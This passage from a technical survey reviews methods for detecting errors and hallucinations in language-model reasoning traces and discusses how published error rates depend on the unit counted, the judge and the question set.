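The best weights also varied by setting. For the 7-billion-parameter model on multi-step facts, only the attention pattern had any weight, while on science the variation in early scores had the most. Someone using RHD on a new model or subject would therefore need labeled traces to find suitable weights, and couldn't rely on any one pattern.

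### Streaming detection

RHD scores a trace after it is finished. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that updates its estimates after every sentence. It estimates whether the latest sentence introduces something false or unsupported, and whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong as a whole. In the Curie trace, the sentence score should rise at "1911 minus 1867 is 46" and fall at the correction, and the overall score should end low because the model recovered.

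To score a sentence, the detector averages the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, weighting the last token about 2.7 times as much as the first because later tokens carry more information about the whole sentence. One probe computes the sentence score from this average, and a second computes the overall score from the average and the sentence score.

During training, the overall probe pays a penalty when it ignores an alarm:

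penalty = max(0, s − o)² × s²,

where *s* is the sentence score and *o* is the overall score. If the sentence score is 0.9 and the overall score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.29. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, it is only 0.01, so weak alarms have little effect. There is no penalty when the overall score is the higher of the two. It can therefore stay high after a single sentence looks fine, and in the researchers' examples it came down only after several sound sentences.

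Lu, Pan and colleagues collected about 200,000 reasoning steps, most of them one sentence long, from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from existing datasets, including one of multi-step factual questions. Claude 4.5 labeled every step, guided by a separate check of whether the final answer was correct. The researchers removed traces with implausible sequences of labels, and people reviewed a sample of the rest. This detector judges individual steps, but its scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, and a judge model's label for a step can depend on the information it is given about the answer.

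| Model | Sentence AUC, new detector | Sentence AUC, SAPLMA | Final AUC, new detector | Final AUC, simple average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 82.8 | 72.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.7 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

SAPLMA is an earlier probe. The "simple average" weights all tokens in the trace so far equally. The final AUC measures how well the overall score at the end of the trace identifies wrong results. The new detector was clearly better than the simple average on Llama, but barely better on the DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three.

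The paper's accuracy figures warrant more caution. The detector was 78% accurate on Llama's finished traces, but labeling every trace as incorrect would have been about 73% accurate.

Early errors were also much harder to catch than later ones. In the first third of Llama's traces, the probe found only about 31% to 34% of the faulty sentences, compared with over 80% in the last third. Precision stayed at about 75% throughout. Missing early errors limits the usefulness of a streaming detector, whose main advantage is that it could stop a model before an early mistake spreads.

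### Looking for the first bad step

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tried to locate the first false step from how hidden states change between steps. They averaged the hidden states in each step into a single point, so a trace became a path through a high-dimensional space. They hypothesized that correct reasoning moves along this path fairly smoothly and that the first error causes a sudden jump.

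They began with a detector they call the teacher. It uses a method called contrastive principal component analysis to find directions in which first errors differ from correct steps, while playing down directions in which correct steps already vary a lot. These are the leading directions of the matrix

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀.

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average positions of first errors and correct steps, C₁ and C₀ describe how widely each group spreads, and α sets how strongly the method avoids ordinary variation. The teacher then measures how far each step moves from the previous one and how abruptly that movement changes. If four steps sat at 1, 2, 3 and 7 on a line, the last move would be 4 units and the one before it 1 unit, a change of 3.

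The teacher cannot be used as a detector in practice because it measures each trace relative to the average of that trace's correct steps, which requires labels showing which steps are correct. Alvarez and Baheri use it to show that hidden states contain a signal, then train a "student" to imitate the teacher without the labels. The student reads the hidden states of the whole finished trace and flags the first step whose score passes a threshold.

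Both methods were tested on ProcessBench and PRM800K, whose steps human annotators had labeled, and on two datasets about factual errors, HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The table shows how often each method correctly located the first error, in percent.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
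| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Simple probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Perplexity | 43.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 78.2 |

On ProcessBench, the student was worse than token entropy or perplexity at finding the first error, although the paper's abstract describes it as outperforming such baselines. The student was better at scoring individual steps, with an AUC of 75.0, compared with 67.8 for the simple probe and 57.1 for token entropy.

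The high score on PRM800K may reflect where the traces end. PRM800K's annotators usually stopped at the first bad step, so in many faulty solutions the last labeled step is the error. If Alvarez and Baheri kept only the labeled steps, a student that could see where each trace ended could often guess the error's location without recognizing the mistake.

The student also transferred poorly to other models and question sets. When trained and tested on the same model's hidden states, it found the first error about 75% of the time. On a different model's hidden states, this fell to between 27% and 35%, and its AUC for individual steps was between 33 and 59. This is perhaps unsurprising, since models differ in how they represent text internally. But the student also did badly on question sets left out of its training, with AUCs between 51 and 63.

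Alvarez and Baheri prove that their approach can locate the first error, but only if that error makes the hidden states move noticeably more than the correct steps before it. They acknowledge that no detector of this kind is guaranteed to find a mistake if the hidden states look the same as in correct reasoning. A false belief that the model holds firmly might well be such a case.

Hidden states sometimes come from a different model than the one that made the mistake. Twelve models wrote ProcessBench's solutions, but Alvarez and Baheri took hidden states from representative Qwen, Llama and Mistral models as these processed the text. In such cases the detector measures how one model responds to another's error, which is closer to judging a solution than to detecting uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

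### Two sanity checks

A detector can score well without using the reasoning if the final answer alone is enough to identify wrong responses. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. Suppose a model had reasoned its way to 46 in the Curie example and written "Final Answer: 46". The FORCE test changes that line to "Final Answer: 44" and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The REMOVE test deletes the line. Both tests keep the original label, so the response still counts as wrong, and a detector that uses the reasoning should still flag it.

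The researchers applied the tests to eight text-only detectors, with ten samples per question. They used five models and four question sets, which covered object tracking, science, mathematics, and cause and effect. The table gives the average AUC over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | What it uses | FORCE | REMOVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact-match repetition | Identical answers | 50 | 51 |
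| Semantic negentropy | Groups of answers with the same meaning | 50 | 54 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Similarity in meaning | 53 | 57 |
| RACE | Reasoning and answers | 53 | 60 |
| Non-contradiction | Contradictions between samples | 55 | 55 |
| Cosine similarity | Similarity in meaning | 57 | 57 |
| BERTScore | Similarity in wording | 57 | 56 |
| TRACT | Hedging, step lengths and shared vocabulary | 67 | 68 |

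Exact-match repetition and semantic negentropy, a rescaled form of semantic entropy, lost all their detection power under FORCE. This was inevitable, because inserting the true answer everywhere makes all ten answers to each question agree. The result confirms that these detectors depend on the answers.

The result for RACE is more damaging, since its purpose is to assess the reasoning. It averaged only 53 under FORCE, and its results were erratic. With Gemma-3-27B, it scored 76 on object tracking but 24 on the science questions, where it usually gave higher suspicion scores to correct responses than to incorrect ones. Reversing those suspicion scores would have raised the 24 to 76, so the text still contained a usable signal, but nobody using RACE would know when to reverse them.

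Under FORCE, some of the other detectors remained partly effective on mathematics. Cosine similarity averaged 70 and non-contradiction 68, so they were responding to something besides the final line. On the science questions, they averaged 54 and 48, respectively.

These results suggest that much of RACE's success on factual questions, where its average AUCs were between 76 and 86, came from the answers. Its small lead over SINdex, which compares only answers, also suggests this. But the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because Zollicoffer and colleagues used different questions and mostly different kinds of model. They also sampled with less randomness, which gives the samples less chance to disagree. They show most detectors' scores on the unaltered responses only in a chart, so the exact size of each drop is unclear.

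Zollicoffer and colleagues built TRACT, the detector that did best. It uses surface features of the text, such as whether hedging increases toward the end and whether the samples use the same words in their middle and last steps. They designed it to exclude the lines that FORCE and REMOVE alter, so its stability under those changes was largely guaranteed. The answers may still improve its performance. If the Curie trace lost its "Final Answer" line, step 6 would still contain "so she was 44", so comparing the words in the last steps of ten traces would partly compare their answers.

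A detector that passes both tests may still not find false statements, because the labels record only whether the original answer was right. TRACT's score of 67 therefore measures how well the style of a trace predicts a wrong answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

That test did not include detectors that use internal signals, so whether RHD or streaming detection would pass is unknown. There is reason to doubt both, because RHD's labels depend mainly on final answers, and the final answer guided Claude's labels for the streaming detector. A probe trained on such labels could learn to recognize that a model is heading for a wrong answer without learning to recognize a false step. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead trained probes on labels for individual names and other entities in long answers.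 Similar labels for reasoning traces would be better suited to catching a false date or prize field.

A more direct test would use only traces with correct answers and measure whether a detector gives higher scores to those that contain a false step. Knowing whether the answer is correct would then not help identify the faulty traces. RACE's labels can't be used for this test because they treat every correct answer as sound, but ProcessBench could be used because it includes solutions that reached the right answer despite a faulty step.

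## How often traces contain errors, and how the count is made

Published error rates for reasoning traces run from about 10% to nearly 50%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers counted. The table below compares the main figures. Most come from studies covered in earlier sections, but two are new. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps of a trace depend on which and had a model judge the reasoning steps. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

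| Study | Model and task | Unit | Judge | Abandoned claims | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Three open models, Tents puzzles they solved | Claim | Program | Counted, except refuted assumptions | 10% false |
| Jiao and colleagues | o1, scored on factual accuracy | Piece of a trace | Trained classifier | Counted | 17% flagged |
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, competition mathematics | Step | Human experts | Few, in finished solutions | 42% wrong |
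| Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, science questions | Step, totaled by trace | Gemini 3 Flash | Counted | 15 flagged per trace |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three 2026 models, physics | Solution | Physicists and models | Counted if false | 45% faulty |
| Wang and colleagues (*Reasoning Jury*) | Nemotron 3 Super, AIME 2026 | Trace | Four open models | Unclear | 46% flagged |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Trace with a correct answer | Human annotators | Harmless errors count | 38% flawed |

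Gekhman and colleagues ran the largest audit, checking 200,000 traces by web search. It is left out here because they do not report how many traces contained a false fact.

The rates in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking models because they were measured in different ways. The physics solutions and the AIME traces have almost the same rate, but the physics rate comes from adjudicated labels on short, tidy solutions, while the AIME rate comes from unchecked machine flags on traces more than ten times as long. The 17% for o1 falls to about 7% after correcting for the classifier's false alarms. The 42% for competition mathematics depends partly on a rule that counts any step derived from a mistake as another mistake.

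Counting steps that follow correctly from an earlier error can raise the error rate several times over. Lee and colleagues label these steps separately, as propagated errors. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME 2024 include steps that the model later endorsed with a remark such as "Looks good". About 2% of those endorsed steps contained an error of their own, and another 20% were propagated errors. Their error rate is therefore about 2% if propagated errors are excluded and about 22% if they are included.

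The choice of questions matters about as much. Mang and colleagues had annotators review 859 correct answers from two versions of one small model. The reasoning was flawed in 14% of the answers on MATH (a standard set of school competition problems), 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on Olympiad problems.

The figure also depends on the judge. On those 859 answers, the annotators found flaws in 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found flaws in 45%. The annotators had accepted 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini flagged, or about one in four. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but the 98% precision they report is for recognizing *sound* solutions.

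### From claims to traces

Suppose a trace makes 30 claims, and each has an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all 30 are true is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so about 45% of such traces contain at least one false claim. Researchers could therefore correctly report an error rate of 2% per claim or about 45% per trace for the same model.

In general, if a share *p* of claims is false and each trace makes *n* of them, the share of traces with at least one false claim is

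P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False claims | 10 claims per trace | 30 claims per trace | 100 claims per trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

A checker's false alarms add up in the same way. If it wrongly flags 3% of true steps, it will flag about 70% of error-free 40-step traces (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). Nemotron's AIME traces are longer, at about 154 steps each, so a false-alarm rate of 0.26% per step would be enough to explain why the jury flagged a third of those with correct answers.

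The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. A model that misreads a question may make ten false claims in one trace and none in the next nine. Models also make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose that four-fifths of the traces answer easy questions, with 0.5% of claims false, and the rest answer hard ones, with 8% false. The overall rate is still 2%. But with 30 claims per trace, about 14% of the easy traces and 92% of the hard ones contain an error. That is about 30% of all traces, compared with the 45% given by the formula.

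If each trace makes 30 claims and 2% of all claims are false, the share of traces with an error can be anywhere from 2% to 60%. It is 2% if every false claim falls in a trace where all 30 claims are false, and 60% (30 × 2%) if no trace has more than one false claim. False alarms also cluster. In the test of ReasonDiag, one misread search result led to a run of 18 flagged steps, which would inflate a count of false steps far more than a count of traces with errors.

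Converting a trace rate to a step rate is no easier, because a trace rate of 45% could mean that each flawed trace has one error or dozens. A researcher who has labels for every step can avoid the formula by calculating both rates directly and publishing them.

Counting by step is also difficult because steps have no fixed size. Wang and colleagues start a new step where a sentence ends and a blank line follows. Lee and colleagues treat most sentences as separate steps and sometimes split them further. By their method, QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2024 averaged 456 steps and about four flagged errors, an error rate below 1%. The same four errors in a trace of 154 longer steps would give a rate of 2.6%. Many of the 456 steps are also plans or remarks ("Wait, let me check that"), which cannot be false but still lower the rate.

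### Errors that never reach the answer

A raw count gives the same weight to an error that the model drops after one line and an error that decides the answer. To tell them apart, Lee and colleagues drew a map of each trace:

1. A model divides the trace into steps. It splits a sentence when the two halves do different jobs, as in "x should be 17, but I should double-check".
2. It labels each step by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact, reasoning, assuming something or stating an answer.
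3. For each step, a model lists the earlier steps that it relies on or responds to, and names the relation, such as inferring, verifying or contradicting.
4. A judge model decides whether each reasoning step is correct. It sees only the steps within two links on the map, which keeps the input short.

Following the links forward from an error shows whether it feeds into an answer. The error is "unused" if it doesn't, "neglected" if it feeds into a correct answer, and "faithful" if it feeds into a wrong one. Both errors in the Curie trace would probably count as unused, since no later step relies on the field of the 1903 prize and the model replaces the 46 before using it.

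The researchers applied this to three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. On average, 79.6% of the errors were unused, 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% contributed to a wrong one. These averages weight each pairing of model and question set equally. Of all 8,134 errors pooled together, 83% were unused.

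This changes comparisons between models considerably. The paper gives total errors for each model, and dividing its GPQA totals by 198 traces gives the following, with two ordinary chat models for comparison:

| Model | Flagged errors per trace | Share unused | Errors per trace that feed into an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 17.2 | 83% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 | 86% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.1 | 75% | 1.8 |
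| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 2.2 | 39% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 2.0 | 29% | 1.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 makes about seven times as many errors as DeepSeek-V3 in total, but about 1.4 times as many errors that feed into an answer. Most of R1's additional errors are in lines of reasoning that it abandoned.

The pattern has exceptions. On AIME, only 64% of gpt-oss-120b's errors were unused and a third contributed to a wrong answer, though the sample was only 61 errors. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, left 90% of its AIME errors unused, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1.

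These figures depend on the accuracy of the judge and the map. People checked 153 of the flagged errors and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were "somewhat" errors and 20% were not errors. DeepSeek-R1's 14.8 per trace might therefore be nearer 9 if only clear errors count, or 12 if "somewhat" errors count too. Any errors the judge missed would raise the count, but this check could not measure them. A link missing from the map could also make a used error look unused. In a hand check of 30 errors marked unused, a missing link was the reason for three. In most of the others, the model had switched to another approach or explicitly corrected itself.

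The researchers also remapped DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1 in place of the Gemini models. The share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share feeding into a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share feeding into a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore looks fairly solid, but the split of the remaining errors between correct and wrong answers depends heavily on which model does the mapping.

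"Unused" describes the written argument, so an error that no later sentence cites could still have influenced the model. For two models, Lee and colleagues compared their map of links between steps with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later step. That measure predicted the map's links little better than picking the nearest steps did.

Excluding every claim a model retracts can also distort the error rate. When a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, the judge rated the earlier step correct in 64% of cases and the replacement correct in 84%. By these ratings, corrections help on balance, but most of the retracted statements were true. Excluding them removes many true statements along with the false ones, so the error rate can rise or fall.

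### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Errors that contribute to a correct answer are hard to notice. To find such errors, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with rewards for correct final answers, then collected four solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems, 680 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions and drafted a list of flaws. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then judged every solution themselves, and could label a flaw "other" if it didn't fit the list. They discarded one problem that needed a missing diagram and four that they could not judge with confidence.

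This model gave 403 correct answers, and the annotators found the reasoning flawed in 152 of them (38%). The paper's breakdown by category covers 131 solutions, somewhat fewer than that total:

| Flaw | Example | Solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected condition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
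| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Most of these are gaps in justification, which can occur in a solution that contains no false statements. The physics annotators generally did not count such gaps as errors, and they faulted only 24 of 154 correct answers (16%). The 38% and the 16% therefore measure largely different things, and comparing them gives little information about which models reason better.

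Two solutions to one problem show how wide a range of cases a single label can cover. The problem describes a process that reflects a point across the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it across the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find its starting point. One round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds return any point to its original position, and the starting point is also (−7, −1). The model mistook each of the three operations for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer still happened to be correct because two and six are both even.

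A second version of the model worked out that two rounds cancel and used this correctly to reach the answer. Then, in an unnecessary check at the end, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). A count of solutions containing an error includes both solutions, although only the first version's lacks a valid argument.

That second version was trained differently, with a reward model that scored the whole solution against a list of criteria for the problem. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 after this training, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer and more detailed working, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. If an evaluator had counted only harmless errors, the training would have appeared to make the model worse.

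Miracle steps may occur because the model already has access to the answer. The researchers made the first version answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model memorized some answers during its initial training, but they acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation. Their comparison also does not rule out other shortcuts.

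Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, but the published rates for them come from questions chosen to provoke it. The researchers picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and for which every correct answer had used flawed reasoning. Each larger model then tried every question once. Annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The o4-mini solutions were often too terse for the annotators to follow easily, which may have raised its figure. All four models' rates would probably have been lower on ordinary questions. The models are also now more than a year old.

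### Whether the model knew better

Error rates also don't show whether the model never learned the relevant fact or learned it but made a mistake when using it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tried to separate these cases by asking the model again. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, identified the first sentence that made the reasoning go wrong.

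If that sentence contradicted the problem or the earlier working, the researchers recorded a "context conflict" and stopped there. Otherwise, the larger model rewrote the mistake as a separate question. Suppose a trace contained the claim that if a + b = 5 and ab = 6, then a² + b² = 11. The new question would be what a² + b² equals, given the same two equations. The correct answer is 13. If the small model answered correctly, the researchers concluded that it already had the necessary knowledge and that the surrounding text had caused the mistake.

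The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as shares of all 2,500 problems, include a repeat of the analysis with a different locator:

| Outcome | Located by Qwen3-235B | Located by gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Context conflict, not asked again | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Wrong again when asked separately | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Right when asked separately | 22.8% | 21.0% |

Hu and colleagues report that the last group makes up nearly 70% of all wrong answers, a total that includes the context conflicts, which were not retried. The small model corrected about 86% of the mistakes it retried. With the other locator, the two shares are 59% and 83%.

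The instructions to the locator define a factual error unusually, as a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem, such as 7 × 8 = 54. By the definitions used so far, most of these are calculation errors or invalid inferences. It is not surprising that a model can multiply 7 by 8 when asked directly, and the result is weak evidence about whether a model that misdates a treaty knows the right date.

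The study also covers only two models of 4 billion parameters each, and only traces that ended in a wrong answer, so it would not have examined the chemistry claim in the Curie trace. One model located each error and a second model checked its work, so both may have misplaced some of the same errors.

A correct answer the second time doesn't prove that the context caused the first mistake. A model that gets 5% of multiplications wrong at random will usually succeed when asked again, whatever text surrounds the question. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have had the model redo the same step several times in its original context. If it usually got the step right there too, the first mistake was due to chance.

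A second experiment is better evidence that context has an effect. The researchers had Qwen3-235B add irrelevant conditions to problems without changing their answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 94.8% to 81.5% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On two harder sets, it fell by 6 to 8.4 points. Irrelevant text can clearly mislead these models, though distractors that another model wrote on purpose may do more harm than a model's own reasoning.

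### Whether reasoning training raises the rate

To settle whether training a model to reason makes it less truthful, Yu and colleagues set out what a comparison would have to show. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability after one specified intervention and ΔF the change in factual reliability, where higher is better for both. The trade-off exists if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F,

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes worth caring about, chosen in advance. Everything else has to match. A training experiment must start both versions from the same base model and keep the other training choices fixed, and both versions must face the same questions and the same evaluator.

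The researchers examined 58 sources, 34 from their survey's collection and 24 from further searches. None showed such a trade-off under matched conditions, even when the researchers dropped the requirements for preset thresholds and for reporting uncertainty.

The closest candidates all fell short. Some compared separately trained systems, whose data and rewards also differed. One study avoided this problem by switching a single model's thinking mode on and off, but its prompts and sampling settings also differed. Accuracy rose overall, although some correct answers became wrong. Studies that gave a model more time to reason found that how often it attempted an answer also changed, and a model that attempts more questions can get more wrong without having lost any knowledge. The Gemini audit linked false facts to wrong answers, but nobody had inserted those facts, so some other property of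 the traces might explain the link.

The question remains open, and Yu and colleagues stress that failing their test does not show that there is no harm. A convincing experiment would train several copies of one base model with each reward, assign the rewards at random, and keep the data, computing budget and evaluation the same.

An experiment on traces would have to specify beforehand whether it measures errors per claim or per trace, because the two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model makes 10 claims per trace before training, of which 4% are false, and 40 claims per trace after training, of which 2% are false. The error rate per claim has halved, but if errors are independent, the share of traces with at least one false claim has risen from 34% to 55%.
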